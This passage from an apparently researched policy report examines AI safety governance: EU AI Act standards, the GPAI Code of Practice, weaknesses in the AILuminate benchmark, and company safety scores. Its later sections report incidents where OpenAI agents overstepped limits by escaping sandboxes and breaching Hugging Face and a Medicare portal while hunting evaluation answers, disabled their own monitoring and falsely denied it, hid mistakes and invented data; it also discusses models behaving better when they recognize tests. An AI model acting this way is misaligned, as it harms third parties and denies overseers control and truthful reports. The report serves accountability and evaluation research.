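CEN and CENELEC missed their original April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards, and then an extended deadline in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists EN 18286 as the only harmonised standard so far and the rest as under development.

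By February 2025, about a dozen officials from the Commission and its in-house research center had reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope of individual standards and how the standards fitted together. The review suggests that the Commission can judge such texts itself. It had relied on the consultancy EY for earlier standards, but confirmed that EY, which also has people on JTC 21, would not assess the AI standards.

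Legislators then postponed the deadlines for companies, partly because the standards were missing. The member states' governments gave final approval to the amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on June 29, 2026. Rules for listed uses such as recruitment now apply from December 2, 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for AI inside regulated products apply from August 2, 2028, a year later. Even though Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* criticizes the changes as "more cosmetic than real".

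Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed the work because they preferred to settle standards internationally. This is possible, but their suspicion is the only evidence. Committees of volunteers are often slow, and this one had to write standards about fundamental rights, which had no real precedent in product safety. Delay also hurts companies, especially small ones, that want to know what the law requires of them.

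Companies have now seen that late standards can postpone the law, so those that dislike the coming rules have less reason to hurry the experts they send to draft the standards. This is a problem whatever the motive for past delays. The European Commission could threaten to write common specifications itself, the kind of pressure Thomas recommends for self-regulators. But in February 2026 it said it had no plans to write any and was considering issuing guidance instead.

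### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these standards includes a test of whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon. The Act deals with general-purpose AI models separately and adds duties for the most capable ones, which it treats as a "systemic risk". As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standards for these models. Developers can instead follow a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which explains how to meet their obligations.

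Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, rather than industry, chaired the process and drafted the text over nine months. More than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society contributed, but developers had better access than the others through dedicated workshops with the chairs. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, which found that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on".

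Gardhouse and colleagues also mention concerns that several American developers had privileged access near the end and too much influence on the final text. Oueslati co-wrote the article they cite for this, so it is not a second, independent source.

The Code's safety chapter is stricter about outside testing than the Frontier Model Forum's guidance. Developers that sign the Code must have qualified, independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to testing it themselves. They can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already met the Code's conditions, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. A developer that finds no evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

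The exception for failed searches could matter a lot because qualified testers are scarce. Still, a developer that relies on it has to explain itself to the Commission's AI Office.

Other parts of the chapter give developers more discretion. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the Code often lets a company choose the measures it considers "appropriate" or "state of the art", as long as it justifies the choice. The Code also requires each company to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains the four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. These roles resemble the layers of control in the White House agreement of September 2026, but under the Code a regulator can ask to see the result.

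Twenty-four developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by 2026. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which is the most relevant to this report.

Signing gives a developer a recognized way to show that it meets the Act's obligations, while a company that doesn't sign must show this by other means. Signing does not create a presumption of conformity, which only harmonised standards can provide. Companies that refuse to sign are still bound by the law, which the Commission has been able to enforce against these developers since August 2026.

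A signature, like membership in the Frontier Model Forum, is weak evidence about any particular model. It is somewhat better evidence than membership, because the signatory has accepted a duty to arrange outside tests and a regulator can ask whether it did. Readers would learn much more from the outside evaluation itself, if the developer published it.

### What the trade associations wanted

CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which opposed California's SB 1047. In March 2025 it criticized the third draft of the Code for keeping "burdensome external risk assessments", among other things. That June it asked EU leaders to pause the rollout of the Act because important parts of the guidance were still missing.

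The association lost the argument over testing, at least in principle, because the final Code kept independent evaluation. It got about half of what it wanted on timing. The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, but companies with high-risk systems got an extra 12 to 16 months. Lobbying may have contributed to that delay, but it is hard to say how much, because legislators also could hardly enforce detailed requirements while the standards were missing.

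DigitalEurope, another technology association in Brussels, could influence the technical rules more directly, because at least two of the experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory identified on JTC 21 also worked for the association. Nobody outside the committee can check which changes they proposed or whether the other members accepted them.

### Capture or expertise?

The argument for industry drafting is that outsiders would write bad standards. The European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies will be the main users of those specifications. It refused to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standards drafting, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems.

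This is a good reason to involve companies in drafting standards. Someone who has never built a recruitment tool may not know where its errors come from or which tests are feasible. But this expertise helps with measuring an error rate, not with deciding how high a rate society should accept. An engineer at Microsoft is no more entitled to decide that than a trade unionist or a judge.

The standards may not set a minimum level of performance. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the standard on accuracy gives metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough for the market. If so, the provider decides. A company could measure its error rate as the standard prescribes, find that it is high, and still declare that the system conforms. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting, warned that a company could "tick all the boxes"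 and the harm might still be there. Leaving out thresholds can be reasonable in a general standard, because an acceptable error rate for a music recommender would be terrible for a medical device, but a standard for one specific use could set one.

A weakness of the capture argument is that it treats industry as a single bloc. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (White and Larsson, 2025) describes standards as the outcome of conflict and compromise between differing interests. Small European firms, for example, have little reason to want rules that suit Microsoft's existing procedures. But the companies that could afford to send several people to every meeting did want something similar. According to Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, global companies prefer European standards to stay close to international ones, and many participants favor best practice over enforceable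 requirements.

These companies probably influence standards more through first drafts than through votes. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing were highly similar to international ones. Of the seven editors listed for those international standards, six came from companies. A consumer group then has to argue for each change, while the company only has to defend the existing text. The Commission caught the wrong definition of risk in ISO/IEC 42001, but reviewers are less likely to notice a missing test or a recommendation ("should") that ought to have been a requirement ("shall").

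The Code of Practice is a useful comparison because independent experts wrote it, while developers explained what was feasible and lobbied for what they wanted. It included a testing duty that a major trade association opposed. The comparison is imperfect, since the Code is voluntary and much less technical than a full set of standards. Even so, it is strong evidence that some people outside industry know enough to write rules for AI developers.

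Companies could keep their seats, with little loss of expertise, if the standards bodies published each expert's employer, each consultant's clients and the source of every proposed change. CEN and CENELEC might object that fewer companies would then speak freely, and the Commission has warned that publication could affect their business model, which depends partly on selling standards. But outsiders could then compare the drafts before and after each company's changes to see whether the requirements had become weaker. This would be better evidence of industry influence than another count of affiliations from LinkedIn profiles.

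## Measurements of industry-built safety tests against model risk

European standards writers have mostly left open how safe a system must be. MLCommons, the engineering consortium that runs the AILuminate benchmark, gives models actual grades, so outsiders can test its work in ways they cannot test a charter or a pledge. The important property of a grade is its validity, the degree to which it tracks the risk it should measure. Three checks would help to establish it:

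- agreement: tests of the same danger by other people put models in roughly the same order;
- prediction: models with worse grades later cause more harm, after allowing for how many people use them;
- stability: the grade survives small changes in wording and deliberate pressure from users.

How well a test predicts harm matters most, because two tests can agree while sharing the same mistake. It is also the hardest thing to check, because catastrophes are rare and nobody keeps a complete count of smaller harms.

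### How AILuminate arrives at a grade

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0 of the benchmark, which covers general-purpose chatbots and 12 categories of hazard.

| Group | Hazard categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; weapons of indiscriminate harm, such as chemical or biological ones |
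| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes, including fraud and hacking; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialized advice on elections, money, health or law |

MLCommons bought 24,000 prompts, mainly from three suppliers. Half are for practice and half are for official grading, and each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts imitate a user who asks outright for something harmful. Others imitate a user who knows a little about safety rules and offers an excuse. None imitates an expert who keeps adjusting an attack until it works.

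MLCommons keeps the official AILuminate prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows why this secrecy matters. Z.ai reported that its model ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding tests, but GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had built and kept private. However, MLCommons tests some models through online interfaces, so a developer that hosts its own model receives the hidden prompts. MLCommons keeps reserve prompts that it can swap in.

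Several language models jointly judge each answer, and people check a small sample. MLCommons does not disclose exactly which models it uses, because a developer could use the same models to filter its own model's answers and earn a perfect score without being perfectly safe. MLCommons designed the evaluation to miss as few harmful answers as possible, which means it also marks many harmless ones as harmful.

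The score is the share of answers that the jury condemns. MLCommons then compares it with the score of a reference system.

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference system's share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference share |
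| Poor | At least 3 times the reference share |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their two scores. At least two small open models will therefore always be graded Good or better, however many harmful answers they give. "Good" means roughly as safe as the best small open models, which may or may not be safe enough for a particular buyer. The standard should rise as those models improve.

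Excellent is the only MLCommons grade with a fixed limit, and it allows 12 bad answers out of 12,000. All 12 could be about weapons. MLCommons also grades each category separately, which would expose such a cluster, but 1,000 prompts per category are too few to detect a rare failure reliably. A model that broke the rules on 0.3% of weapons prompts, three times the limit for Excellent, would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score in that category.

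The scoring rules for specialized advice are a clearer problem. Judges check whether an answer on health, law, money or elections includes a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is correct. A chatbot could recommend a dangerous drug dose and still pass by telling the user to consult a doctor. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't cover inaccurate medical advice, but a reader who sees only a good grade for "specialized advice" might assume it does.

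### Who pays and whose models get grades

MLCommons is a 501(c)(6) organization, like the Frontier Model Forum, and its member organizations fund it. Ghosh and colleagues say that its board balances academia, small companies and large ones. Anyone could join the working group that designed AILuminate. One of the effort's three chairs worked at Google and the other two worked at universities. The other contributors included employees of Nvidia, Meta and Google DeepMind, and one person from the European Commission's AI Office.

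MLCommons first graded models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which it considered the developers of greatest public interest. Google and Meta employees helped design this test of their own employers' models. Sponsors of the work could also choose to have their models included, so a sponsor that expected a bad grade could presumably stay out.

MLCommons advertises "rigorous, independent evaluation". Its AILuminate benchmark is reasonably independent of any single developer, since no one company controls the prompts, the jury and the board. It is much less independent of developers as a group, who might all prefer a test that models can pass with ordinary safety training and could produce one without anyone cheating.

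Unlike the Forum, MLCommons has rules that a developer can break. A developer may not use techniques that raise a score without making the model correspondingly safer. It may not advertise a model's grade after changing the model's weights, instructions or safety features, and it must label results from withdrawn versions of the benchmark as obsolete. MLCommons can publicly correct the record or permanently ban a system. It relies partly on developers' own declarations to find violations, so the rules will work better against careless developers than deceitful ones.

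### Grades under attack

No system earned Excellent in version 1.0. MLCommons later graded 39 text systems twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with jailbreaks, and published the results as MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*:

- With ordinary prompts, three systems earned Very Good and none earned Excellent.
- Under attack, no system did better than Good.
- Of the 39 systems, 35 received a lower grade under attack, 29 of them by one grade and six by two.
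- Five of those six dropped from Good to Poor.

No system did better under attack, so the ordinary grade was a reliable upper limit, but it was a poor guide to how far a system would fall. A buyer choosing between two systems graded Good could have picked one that fell to Fair under attack or one that fell to Poor.

The four systems that kept their grades were not necessarily robust. All three systems graded Very Good were downgraded, so these four must have started at Good or below, and any that started at Poor could not have dropped further.

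The published scale sets the boundaries of Good at 7.7% and 23.1% of answers breaking the rules, which implies that the reference system broke them in about 15.4% of its answers. A system could therefore earn Good even if the jury found violations in more than a fifth of its answers. If the prompts are spread evenly over the 12 categories, a system that answered every weapons prompt harmfully and every other prompt safely would score about 8.3% and earn an overall grade of Good.

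These percentages probably overstate the true rates, because the jury marks so many harmless answers as unsafe. The size of the falls is also uncertain, because developers could have trained on the 1,200 publicly available prompts that MLCommons used for the ordinary grades. If some did, the ordinary grades made their models look safer than they were, and the measured falls are too large.

MLCommons gives mixed advice on how to use the results. Ghosh and colleagues want the overall grade to help non-experts with decisions such as whether to release or buy a system, but they warn that the margin of error can span more than one grade. For the jailbreak benchmark, MLCommons concedes that the jury's error rates are "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". The scores are more useful for checking whether a developer's safeguards have improved since the last version.

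A test with a fixed set of attacks would also underestimate the risk from a determined attacker. In a pilot study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts to the model under test, and the attack success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds. Attacks that worked on one system were often less effective on another, so a common list may miss weaknesses specific to each model.

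In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI ranks four named models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. MLCommons removed the names of all 39 systems, so readers can't directly check whether its grades put the same models in the same order.

There is even less evidence on prediction, and nobody appears to have shown that models with better AILuminate grades go on to cause less harm. Ghosh and colleagues list ways the benchmark could mislead people, including the risk that test prompts do not resemble real use. They give three remedies for that risk, but MLCommons had adopted none of them. It had a reasonable justification, because collecting real requests about suicide or child abuse would invade users' privacy.

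### Safety scores and general ability

A safety score can rise for reasons that have little to do with safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general knowledge and reasoning. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with general ability and with the amount of computing power used in training. A company could therefore build a more capable model in the usual way and present the higher score as progress on safety.

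How much this matters depends on the size of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, differences in general ability would account for 81% of the variation in safety scores (0.9 squared), leaving 19% for everything else, including the developer's work on safety. At 0.3, they would account for 9%.

A high correlation between safety scores and capability is not always a defect. A more capable model may be better at noticing that a request is harmful, which would make users safer. The correlation is more worrying when danger also grows with capability. A model that knows more biology could score higher on a safety test and also be more useful to somebody who wants to make a weapon.

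Later evidence suggests that resistance to jailbreaks depends only weakly on a model's general capability. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, includes data from a competition in which people attacked many models. More capable models resisted somewhat better, but the speaker attributed most of the improvement to developers' effort and investment. In late 2025, Concordia AI similarly found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, according to *10 key insights*, a summary of the first report from its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform.

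This mildly supports AILuminate, which also measures whether models refuse harmful requests. If refusal depends mainly on effort, a better grade is some evidence of how hard a developer has tried to make its model refuse them. The 2024 finding is still a good reason to ask how closely a new safety score correlates with general ability whenever a company advertises one.

Combining many dangers in a single score can also hide how a model performs on each one. *DeepSight* (2026) ranks 14 models on nine severe risks. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking had the best overall score but the worst score for manipulation. GLM-4.5-Air came last overall but first on one of the nine risks. The overall scores spanned only about 13 percentage points, so the ranking could easily mislead a buyer worried about one specific danger.

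### CAICT's ratings and outside tests

CAICT rated 11 of 15 Chinese coding models medium or high risk in 2025. Two outside organizations tested Chinese models at about the same time.

CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Concordia AI tested how well models from 15 developers worldwide resisted 31 jailbreaks. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently.

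All three testers therefore found weak safeguards in Chinese models in 2025. This is the best available evidence that CAICT's tests measure something real, but it applies only to the models as a group, because CAICT's ratings are anonymous. Outsiders can't tell whether CAICT tested R1-0528, the model in CAISI's 94% result, so they can't check whether its rating agrees with CAISI's finding of weak safeguards.

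CAISI and Concordia AI name their models, so readers can at least compare those two. Concordia AI found that open-weight and proprietary models were about equally safe on the whole, while CAISI found a very large gap between DeepSeek's open-weight models and American ones. Both results can be right, because Concordia AI averaged over many proprietary models, including some with weak safeguards, and one of CAISI's four American models, gpt-oss, also had open weights.

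One organization's tests of a single danger can also give conflicting results. In July 2026, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of 30 cyber requests with an obviously malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. CAISI then gave it 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, without the malicious framing, and it refused none. A certifier that used only the first test would have had good reason to pass the model. AILuminate's hacking prompts are more like the first test, since they imitate users with bad intentions who ask a single question.

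Concordia AI ran two tests of whether models refuse harmful biology questions. On the first, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, compared with 15% on the second. With a pass mark of 80%, more than twice as many models would have passed the first test as the second.

Measurements of ability seem to agree better. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reaches the same conclusion for narrow cyber tasks. The two institutes work together, so their findings are not fully independent. But an attack on a test system either works or doesn't, which leaves less room for judgment than deciding whether an answer was too helpful.

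Even tests of ability are sensitive to the wording of instructions. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out Z.ai's recommended prompt, which mainly sets the format of the answer. A similarly trivial change could alter a grade near a boundary.

Concordia AI's newer results show that all the 2025 comparisons are becoming outdated. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold.

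### The outsiders' own interests

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, responded to the DeepSeek results by saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI's mission includes ensuring US dominance of international standards, according to NIST's page for it under its new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That mission gives it a motive to find faults in Chinese models.

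CAISI also reports results that do not serve this interest, such as its finding that GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known attack that tried to hijack it while it worked as an agent. But its comparisons of safeguards need some care because the test conditions differed. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on, as the public gets them. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers rather than through Z.ai's service, where the results might have been different. This was a fair test of what someone who downloads the model can do, but less fair to Z.ai as a chatbot provider.

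Concordia AI has closer ties to the companies it rates. DeepSeek paid it for a risk assessment in 2026, and that November it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Z.ai (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI might hesitate to publish a harsh rating of a partner. The framework is not especially lenient, though, since it recommends that developers of open-weight models set more cautious limits for release than developers who keep control of their models, which could delay Z.ai's own products.

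These interests differ enough from each other, and from those of CAICT's ministry, to make the three testers' agreement more convincing.

### When a model recognizes the test

All these scores rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same in a test as in real use, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models increasingly tell the two apart. Suppose a model would give harmful answers to 30% of dangerous requests from real users. That rate would be Fair on the scale of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. If the model recognized 80% of the prompts as a test and refused all of those, its measured rate would be 6%, which is Very Good.

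Hidden prompts do not prevent this, because a completely new prompt can still look like a test. Models may also get better at recognizing tests as they become more capable. Scores could then rise with general ability, as in the 2024 study, even if behavior in real use stayed the same or got worse.

Models also misidentify their environments. Last Week in AI reported in 2026 that Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had classified a real environment as simulated and published a malicious package to a public software library. In the same review, Opus 4.7 kept attacking after it had identified its environment as real. The Mythos case suggests that classifying an environment as a test can affect a model's behavior, but the Opus case shows that a correct classification doesn't guarantee better behavior. A tester who sees only the final score cannot tell how the model classified its environment.

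Testers also cannot rely on what a model says about itself. On an honesty test in Concordia AI's 2025 report, 30% of models scored below 50 out of 100 and only four scored above 80. Comparing test results with records of real use would be more convincing, but developers hold most of those records.

### Everyday and catastrophic harms

AILuminate's grades are probably most informative about everyday harms, such as hateful text, encouragement of self-harm and simple advice on fraud. With these harms, the person asking is usually an ordinary user, as in most of the test's prompts, and the harmful answer is itself a large part of the damage. Average rates matter because millions of people use the same chatbot. The test is also large enough to distinguish a model that fails 2% of the time from one that fails 10%. A buyer choosing a customer-service chatbot could sensibly prefer one graded Very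 Good to one graded Fair, although models may do worse in long conversations than on the test's single questions.

An average is much less useful when one success is enough for a disaster, because an attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63%. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) argues that single-question benchmarks in general, including AILuminate, understate the risk from repeated attempts. Cisco sells security products for AI and benefits from such concerns, but Ghosh and colleagues also expect an expert attacker to get substantially more harmful answers than their test does.

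Catastrophic risk depends on what a model can do as well as on what it refuses, but AILuminate measures only refusals. A strong model that refuses 999 out of 1,000 questions about weapons might be more dangerous than a weak one that answers them all but gets the chemistry wrong. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a more direct test of this risk, in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of its 10 attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

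Refusals provide even less protection in open-weight models because users can remove the safeguards. CAISI therefore treats its results on GLM-5.2's safeguards as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

A good AILuminate grade should therefore barely change estimates of catastrophic risk. A bad grade in the weapons category deserves more attention, at least if the model is capable, because a model that helps a clumsy user who asks directly will probably help an expert too.

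## Members' conduct and incidents compared with their assurances

Many safety claims are about a company's conduct rather than its models' answers. A developer may promise to test before release, protect its models from theft and warn governments about dangers. Two groups of researchers have scored companies on such promises. The incidents of 2026 provide a harder test, because one of the best-scoring developers lost control of its agents.

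### Scores for promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

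The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, and the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where ten or eleven of them scored zero, depending on which of two published scores for Palantir is right. A company may have scored zero there only because it keeps its security arrangements secret, which can be sensible.

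The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies more on judgment. For the summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence through June 3 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results on a scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. Anthropic led with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). All four belong to the Forum. The other five (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) scored below 0.9.

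| Measure | Forum members | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, all 30 indicators | 74.4% (6 companies) | 40.7% (10 companies) |
| The same, without two indicators that reward membership | 72.6% | 42.1% |
| AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | 2.07 (4 companies) | 0.64 (5 companies) |

### Did membership make the difference?

These gaps are large, but they can't show that joining the Forum improved anyone's conduct. Part of the first gap is circular, because Wang and colleagues counted Forum membership as a way of sharing information on risks, which earned Amazon and Anthropic two points each. Dropping the two indicators behind those points for every company narrows the gap from 34 percentage points to 30.

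Selection is a bigger problem, because both studies give credit for some of the things the Forum requires of applicants, such as a safety framework and support for outside evaluation. A careful company would score well and qualify for membership even if the Forum had no effect on it. The White House commitments also suit frontier developers better than companies that mostly use other companies' models and have few model weights to protect.

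Timing probably explains less. All six members signed the commitments in the first round, in July 2023, so they had longer to publish evidence than later signatories. But Inflection, which never joined the Forum, also signed in that round and scored only 37%.

A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, so researchers could score both companies in early 2024 and again a year later, then compare the changes with those at companies that stayed out. Two companies are a very small sample, but the comparison would at least separate the Forum's effect on its members from what they were already like.

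Both studies also reward disclosure. Anthropic received all four points for marking AI-generated audio and images because it made no such models, which added 13 percentage points to its score. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. All four Forum members answered its survey, but only one of the five other companies, Z.ai, did. Z.ai scored only 0.01 more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer, so the survey alone is unlikely to explain the gap between members and the other companies.

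High-scoring companies also broke promises. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published a framework.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

At the start of summer 2026, OpenAI had, on paper, one of the best records on testing. It had earned all three points for red-teaming in the White House study and ranked first in the Index's risk assessment domain. It had also tested its sandboxes, the isolated virtual computers where agents work, and invested in monitoring its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they go.

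That July, its agents broke out of the sandboxes and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main events:

- On May 12, an agent in training left a note for other agents in a shared service for installing software.
- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled the next incident did not know how serious this was.
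- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its tests.
- Between July 10 and 12, agents used exposed login credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take over parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- On July 19, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm. Staff made the connection to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21.

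Hugging Face therefore went public three days before OpenAI's monitoring detected anything. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring flagged the compromise and that the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

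An evaluation that OpenAI ran to decide on safeguards caused the harm. The agents were taking the evaluation, a hacking test called ExploitGym, and looking for the answers. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

A certificate for OpenAI's products would have been little help here. The agents mainly ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely in the same test. An honest certifier could have passed ChatGPT for good reasons and learned nothing about the experiment that went wrong. The Index came closer to addressing this problem because it advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks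 of internal use before broad use.

OpenAI calculates that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had monitors before the incident too, but did not run them on these evaluations. If an auditor had asked whether OpenAI monitored its models, OpenAI could truthfully have said yes. A standard would be more useful if it required auditors to ask which training runs and tests the monitors cover.

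The Frontier Model Forum published a brief on incident reporting on May 12, the day of the agent's first note, and one on security practices for agents on June 3. As of September 10, no title on its publication list referred to the intrusion, though members may have exchanged details through the Forum's private channel. In its public account, OpenAI credits the security company CrowdStrike for outside help and says that two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, independently investigated the models' behavior and published their own report.

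### Warnings from inside

Well before the agents did any damage, two OpenAI employees warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

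The newspaper saw the messages. OpenAI's own account supports the substance of the warning, because the monitors did not run on the tests that went wrong. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) adds that OpenAI missed several technical warning signs in the weeks before the breach. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the newspaper's findings.

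The companies in the White House study had promised to empower their trust and safety teams. For one indicator, Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that such a team had enough resources or authority. OpenAI did not earn the point, but neither did 13 of the other 15 companies, so the indicator did not distinguish OpenAI from most of them.

Nothing in the coverage suggests that the employees' warnings reached an association. The Forum's directors are company executives, so an employee whose executives had dismissed a warning would have had little reason to take it to the Forum. An auditor limited to predefined documents, as Google proposed in June, would probably have missed the emails, but one who could interview staff in private might have heard about them. The Times published its findings on September 29, the same day OpenAI signed the Joint Commitment, which promises independent audits.

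### The Medicare portal

The Australian case was more about disclosure than testing. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data from Australia's public health insurance system, and accessed public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government did not learn of the breach until September, and told the public later that month.

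Prime Minister Anthony Albanese considered the direct effects minor but complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the breach (quoted in Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the case in a speech at the United Nations and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Three other government systems may have been affected, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026).

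OpenAI promised in 2023 to work towards sharing information about risks with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this in the White House study, because both had agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to their models. Those agreements were a reasonable basis for the score but poor evidence of how quickly OpenAI would warn a foreign government about a break-in.

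How bad the delay looks depends on when OpenAI learned of the breach. If it knew in June, it withheld the information for about three months. If it discovered the breach only while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face incident, its larger failure was in monitoring. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra, so officials may also have contributed to the delay in telling the public.

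The news came from OpenAI and the Australian government, not from an industry association. The Forum's May brief on incident reporting sets no deadline for members. SAFA might set one, since its reported tasks include incident rules.

### OpenAI's list of cases

OpenAI has published a growing list of cases in which its agents misbehaved. The list had 19 cases by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). 杨 writes that in the cases on record by the end of September, agents had tried to break into organizations' systems, including US government websites, and had hidden their own mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to the public internet without permission.

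On October 20, OpenAI described two more recent cases, which ABC News covered in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026). The agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The list gives auditors particular failures to look for elsewhere, but it is less useful as a measure of risk. Nineteen cases among a thousand agent runs would indicate a much higher risk than nineteen among a hundred million. The small number of cases after June might mean that OpenAI's new controls worked, or that its staff had not finished reviewing the later records. OpenAI also decided for itself what belonged on the list, because no association had set common criteria. The lack of criteria also makes the list hard to compare with earlier assurances, since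 a promise to test and monitor agents doesn't specify how many such cases would break it.

### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

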